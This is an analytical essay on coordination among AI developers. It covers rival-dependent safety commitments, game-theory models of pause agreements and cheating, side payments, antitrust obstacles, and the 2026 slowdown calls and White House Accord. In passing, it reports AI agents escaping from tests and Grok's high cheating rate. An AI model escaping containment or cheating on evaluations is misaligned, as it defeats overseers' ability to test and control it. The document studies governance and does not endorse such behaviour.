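The two decisions came about two months apart, but this does not show that Anthropic was following OpenAI's example. Both companies had seen AI agents escape from tests that summer, and each gave reasons about its own models. To find out whether one company's delay changes another's plans, researchers would need the second company's internal schedule from before the first company's announcement. The launch date alone does not show whether the second company moved its launch forward, pushed it back or kept to its plan.

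### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A company can also announce in advance how it will respond to its rivals, as OpenAI did in 2025 with the clause that lets it adjust its safety requirements if a rival is less careful. Anthropic's equivalent is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

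The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July justifies the change with a weakest-link argument that, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Three commitments in an appendix depend on competitors, and two of these concern "highly capable" models, which could roughly replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

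| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
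| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This condition fits the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that a lead lets a team take more safety precautions. It also gives rivals some influence over Anthropic's speed. If a rival announces a breakthrough, Anthropic may be released from its promise, so a company that wants time to catch up has a reason to hide its progress, which may prolong the delay. That secrecy makes it harder for companies to slow down together.

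The promise to match careful competitors instead gives rivals a reason to be open, because if they can prove their systems are safe, Anthropic must do the same. But the promise applies only if there is strong evidence about every serious competitor. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of providing it, the chance that all four would is only 41%. When Anthropic has no clear lead and even one serious competitor is careless or secretive, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic also says in the policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

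OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless, while two of Anthropic's three commitments require it to strengthen its safeguards if rivals are careful. A competitor that believed both companies would therefore have reason to be careful, because its recklessness could lead OpenAI to loosen its safeguards and its caution could help lead Anthropic to tighten its own. The documents do not show that any competitor has reasoned this way, and a rival that improves its safeguards may instead be responding to customers, regulators or an accident of its own.

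Rivals must also judge whether the promises will last. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so a competitor that relied on a commitment might not learn until that day that it had been dropped.

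## Agreements between unequal firms

A company can quickly rewrite its safety policy, so its rivals may prefer an agreement that binds everyone. Such an agreement has to meet two conditions. The participation condition is that each firm expects to do better inside the agreement than in the race that would follow if it refused to join. The cheating condition is that no firm expects to do even better by signing the agreement and then secretly breaking it. Identical firms all meet or all fail each condition. When firms differ, the firm with the least to gain from joining can prevent an agreement by refusing to sign, and the firm with the most to gain from cheating can end one by breaking it.

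### One firm that would rather race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two identical firms that start level at the safety threshold meet the participation condition when the constant hazard above it, $\lambda$, is at least as large as the profit growth they give up by pacing:

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, the same condition determines whether a firm cheats, because speeding up only starts the race. Cheating is more attractive when progress is hidden.

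The condition extends to unequal firms if each firm has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose $g = 1/2$, the hazard is 0.75 and the discount rate is 3. A diversified company's profits depend moderately on how capable its AI is. A start-up has little to lose today, but its profits would grow quickly with better models.

| | Diversified company ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$) | Start-up ($\alpha=3$, $\beta=1$) |
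|---|---|---|
| Growth given up by pacing | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Value of pacing, per unit of current profit | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Value of racing, per unit of current profit | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The diversified company wants to pace and the start-up wants to race. Once the start-up is above the threshold, its systems expose both firms to the hazard, whatever the diversified company does. Holding back would then cost the diversified company profits without making it safer, so it races too.

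Beliefs can block an agreement in the same way. The common rule in Gan's calibration lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, the extra 51 months reduce a firm's expected payoff by 12%. A firm that puts the risk of the race below 12% would therefore refuse, even if it thought the rule would eliminate that risk. For a firm that discounts at 1% a month, perhaps because its investors are impatient, the threshold is 40%. A firm that is confident in its own systems might still agree, because it might fear its rivals' systems.

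### Why unequal firms make weak cartels

Economists have studied the cheating condition mostly in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. In *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, Olivier Compte, Frédéric Jenny and Patrick Rey (2002) model firms with limited production capacity. They find that unequal capacities often make a cartel harder to sustain, because small firms cannot punish a large one.

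In a simple example, two firms have no production costs, and customers will buy 100 units in total at a price of up to 1. The firms agree to charge 1 and share sales in proportion to capacity. A firm that cheats charges slightly less and sells as much as it can produce. From then on, its rival punishes it by selling its own full capacity at a low price, which leaves the cheat only the customers that the rival cannot serve.

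| Firm | Earns under the agreement | Extra earnings from cheating once | Loss in each period of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal firms, capacity 80 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Large firm, capacity 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Small firm, capacity 60 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 |

Total capacity is 160 whether the firms are equal or unequal. One period of punishment cancels an equal firm's gain from cheating. The large firm gains 37.5 from cheating but loses only 22.5 per period of punishment, because its rival can serve only 60 customers and the other 40 still have to buy from the large firm at the full price. The large firm therefore has to care more about the future than an equal firm would to keep to the agreement.

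Experiments support this. In *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2008) had people take the role of firms in markets of this kind. For a given number of firms, prices were lower when capacities were unequal.

Companies that agreed to slow down AI would punish a violation by returning to full speed. By the logic of cartels, two companies of similar size could deter each other with this threat, but a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could hardly deter the leader.

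### Why similar rivals have less time to respond

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in a model of two countries that agree to pause. The follower starts six months behind. In the main example, both countries have the same payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| A country advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| A country keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

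The countries pay for inspections, which uncover a secret advance at an average rate of $m$ per month. A discovery helps only if it comes within the response window, $w$, which is the time before the cheat's lead becomes decisive. If the cheat is the follower, Gan sets $w$ equal to the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. If the inspectors discover the advance in time, the other country restarts and both race.

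A secret advance therefore pays 1.0 if inspectors discover it in time and 3.2 if they do not. It is no better than the 2.5 from pausing if the chance of discovery is at least $0.7/2.2$, or 32%. Since that chance is $1-e^{-mw}$, the cheating condition is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0} = \frac{0.383}{w}$$

The participation condition sets an upper limit on $m$. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by $27m$, and a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an $m$ above 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

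The window depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, which slows down as the gap closes. The costs below follow from Gan's formulas:

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from copying | Response window (months) | Cost of the inspections needed | Payoff from pausing after that cost | Would both countries join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
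| 61% | 9.1 | 1.14 | 1.36 | Yes |
| 41% | 7.6 | 1.36 | 1.14 | Yes |
| None; as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 2.35 | 0.15 | No |

If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as a 12-month window would. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the assumed price, but both would if inspections cost half as much.

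The window also shrinks during the pause. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. In the main example, the window falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement stays worthwhile until month 31.8. If both countries do the same amount of safety research during the pause and can verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and stays worthwhile until month 25.5.

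If the countries are exactly level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so no amount of monitoring can prevent cheating if even the smallest lead is decisive. If only a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement can last for 12.4 months.

### Which differences help an agreement

The two results rest on different assumptions about what a cheat gains and what its rival can do about it.

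| | Cartel with unequal capacities | Gan's pause agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Extra sales for one period | A lead that the rival may be unable to reverse |
| Discovery | Always after one period | Depends on inspections |
| Time to respond | Unimportant | Shorter when the follower has more computing power |
| Effect of the response | Weak if the rival is small | Always restores the same race |
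| Stakes | Unequal, like the capacities | Equal in the main example |

In Gan's model, even a weak country can respond to a secret advance by restarting, which makes the contest even again, so the model leaves out the problem that weakens unequal cartels. Compte and colleagues' model has no time pressure, because punishment works equally well whenever it begins.

When Gan drops the assumption of equal stakes, inequality can again shorten the agreement. If the leader would win 55% of the control at stake in a race, the follower gains less from the agreement, which then lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9. If the leader would win only 45%, the agreement lasts 25.7 months. In these examples, the agreement therefore lasts longest when the leader is well ahead in technology and the follower has slightly more to gain from the agreement.

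The result that best fits AI companies depends on what they agree to delay. If two companies agree not to launch a product before a certain date, either can respond to the other's early launch with its own, but a small company's response may be too weak. If they agree not to train more capable models, a company that cheats might use its new model to make the next one, and a late response may achieve nothing. Gan's result is more relevant to agreements about training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all do frontier research without copying each other, so they are probably closer to the bottom row of the table of response windows than to the top.

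The threat to resume racing must also be believable. In the example it is, because a country that discovers cheating prefers the race, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. Greater danger gives rivals more reason to agree, but it can also make this threat less believable. Gan also tries the much higher risks of the 18-month scenario, in which a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than resume racing, so no inspections can deter the follower from cheating. A race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of joint safety research, and the agreement is possible from then until month 10.4.

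### When some developers have many more rivals

Inequality might also reduce the need for an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Theodor Cimpeanu, Francisco Santos and colleagues, 2022) builds on the game of Han, Pereira and colleagues, in which developers work safely or unsafely and imitate whoever is doing well. In this version, the developers are on a network, and each one races against and copies only its neighbours. In some networks all developers have the same number of neighbours, while in scale-free networks most have a few and a small number of hubs have very many.

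In the scale-free networks, unsafe conduct spreads less when everybody would be better off working safely, so there is less need for regulation. This is probably because, as in other games on networks, hubs earn more by taking part in more races, and many neighbours copy them. An unsafe hub earns less once its neighbours become unsafe too, while a safe hub does well once its neighbours become safe. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence the whole population by acting on a minority of developers.

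The developers here differ in how many rivals they have, but not in computing power or in what they would lose in a catastrophe. The few frontier companies all compete directly with each other, so they resemble the fully connected network, where the benefit disappears. The result may apply better to the thousands of firms that build products on AI models and copy the practices of a few large suppliers. It also depends on repeated imitation, which gives no protection against a catastrophe that happens before safe conduct has spread.

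### Paying the reluctant firm

If one firm gains a lot from an agreement and another loses a little, the first can pay the second to join. In the earlier example, suppose the diversified company's current profits are ten times the start-up's. Pacing adds 0.36 to the diversified company's value and lowers the start-up's by 0.07, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. The payment has to come in instalments that stop if the start-up speeds up, or the start-up could take the money and race anyway.

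Side payments can also prevent cheating. Suppose the leader in Gan's example promises the follower 0.2 at the end of the pause if both have complied. Pausing is then worth 2.7 to the follower and 2.3 to the leader. By Gan's formulas, the shortest window that allows an agreement falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months, so the agreement lasts until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. But if the leader pays more than about 0.24, it would rather cheat or refuse to join. A payment of 0.24 lowers the required window only to 5.0 months, so side payments can't sustain an agreement with a follower that can catch up in 4.4 months.

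Payments also reward firms for seeming reckless. A start-up that would have joined the agreement without payment has a reason to say it intends to race, and a new company might enter the industry just to be paid to slow down. If several firms benefit from the start-up's restraint, each would prefer that the others pay.

A windfall clause is a promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that firms benefit from making this promise in a wide range of scenarios. They make it more often when the race is more dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities.

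In Gan's calibration, a clause requiring every firm to give away two thirds of its prize would reduce the prize to the size of the retained stake. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%, and each firm's expected payoff would rise by a third because survival would be much more likely.

The clause would not slow down a firm with no retained stake. Such a firm has nothing else to compare the prize with, so its gain from better odds is 5% a month whatever the size of the prize. Even if the risk still fell to 49%, giving away two thirds of its only possible income would reduce its expected payoff by about a third. A start-up might therefore reject a clause that suits Google, although start-ups are the firms that most need a reason to slow down.

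The clause would work better for such firms if the money went to the losers. Suppose three firms with no other stake agree that the winner keeps 60% of the prize and each loser gets 20%. Expected income stays the same, but a firm's gain from better odds falls from 5% to 2% a month, because winning now adds only 40% of the prize to the 20% the firm would get by losing. However, competition authorities try to stop companies from sharing profits in this way.

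### Limits that depend on capability

An agreement could forbid all firms from going beyond a certain level of capability until safety research has caught up. The leader would have to stop first, while the laggards could continue until they reached the same level. This resembles the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits and the laggard races.

An agreement could instead delay every firm by the same number of months, which leaves their odds of winning unchanged. Suppose a leader is one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, and the prize is three times the leader's retained stake. At Gan's value for decisiveness, the leader has a 55% chance of winning, and an equal delay preserves it. A ceiling that lets both rivals catch up cuts that chance to 33% and, if there is no catastrophe, cuts the value of the leader's position by a quarter.

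Ignoring discounting, the leader would accept the ceiling only if it raised the chance of survival by about a third. If racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, the ceiling must reduce the risk to about 67%, which seems achievable. If racing carries a 25% risk, the ceiling would have to remove almost all of it. Whether the leader agrees therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the race is. The laggards gain from the ceiling even if they think the danger is small, because it improves their chance of winning.

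Another drawback of a ceiling is that once all the firms reach it, they are evenly matched, which in Gan's agreement model gives them the least time to respond to cheating. A rule that lets lagging firms catch up only partway would be harder to negotiate but easier to enforce.

### When slowing down together is illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Agreements on prices or output are usually illegal whatever their purpose. According to Gan, US Department of Justice guidance allows a more flexible test, weighing the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition, for qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could resemble either kind, since it might prevent a catastrophe but would also delay better products.

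Gan's agreement model shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause, with 0.9 coming from lower risk and 0.6 from spending less on development. Companies would also save on development, so some of them might want to slow down together even if AI were perfectly safe. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics' related worry that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

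*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together on safety would attract the attention of competition authorities. Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what existing law permits. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that this problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Such an offer would meet both conditions for an agreement, but accepting it could be illegal.

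The authorities have given AI companies little encouragement to coordinate. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wants the United States to be an AI giant, but without unlawful collaboration, according to the headline of Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether coordinating the release of new capabilities needs special protection or whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

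Most of the remedies above would make the legal problem worse, because side payments and shared profits between competitors look more like a cartel than a safety standard does. A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limits itself, since companies can obey a law without making an agreement with each other.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Pressure for an agreement grew during the summer. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Sam Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training and that companies might have to pace AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

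On 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published a plan that day with three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

| Step | Who has to act | Connection to the two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators get ongoing, employee-like access to each company | Each company; Anthropic committed itself at once | Makes cheating easier to discover |
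| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | Reduces what a firm loses to its rivals by slowing down |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible | Governments | Reduces the fear that foreign rivals will take the lead |

Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He says a coordinated slowdown would provide this time without taking away companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That is plausible for a rule that delays every company equally. A ceiling on capability would reduce Anthropic's advantage if Anthropic were ahead, and a company that is behind may not want a rule that keeps it behind.

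The public statements show that the chief executives would like their rivals to slow down, as firms do in almost every model of an AI race. They are weak evidence that any company would slow down if it could secretly continue. Such statements are also easy to make, although they turned out to carry a legal risk. Eight days later, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow AI down, and they cite the companies' public statements as evidence. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*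 (Scripps News, 2026).

### What the White House Accord asks of its signatories

Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Those at the meeting included Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

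Gan, who quotes from the accord, lists its four layers of control. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties or limit on speed. It says turning the steps into law may make sense later, and the White House is considering this, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

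The accord meets the participation condition because it requires so little of the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories have different reasons to like an accord that includes audits but no limit on speed. They have not explained their signatures in these terms, so the entries below are inferences from their businesses and positions in the race.

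| Signatory | What it may gain from audits | What a limit on speed might cost it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trust from customers and investors after the attack on Hugging Face | Part of the growth that investors expect |
| Anthropic | Rivals have to pay for outside evaluation, which it already has | Revenue it needs for its computing commitments |
| Google | Protection for its older businesses at little cost relative to its income | Less than the others, if everyone has to slow down |
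| Meta | A say in standards that may affect open weights | Its chance to catch up, if every firm is delayed equally |
| xAI | A better reputation, despite Grok's high cheating rate | Its chance to catch up, as with Meta |
| Nvidia | More trust in AI, and so more demand for chips | Sales of chips for training new models |

Nvidia's position is the clearest, because it sells more chips when other companies race. Huang said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned" and that trust and innovation do not conflict.

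Anthropic's signature fits this pattern less well, because Amodei had asked for limits on speed two weeks earlier. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as companies accepting responsibility for AI safety. Amodei may have signed because audits are close to the first step of his own plan. A company that already works with outside evaluators also loses little when its competitors have to hire them.

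Audits could make a later limit on speed more feasible by making inspections cheaper, and the cost of inspections matters a great deal in Gan's agreement model. Evaluators who already work inside a company could check its training runs at little extra cost. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results, and an auditor who reports only to a company's own board cannot reassure its rivals. To support a later agreement, evaluators would have to measure how much computing power each company uses for capability research and report any breach to the other signatories, or to a government, within a few months.
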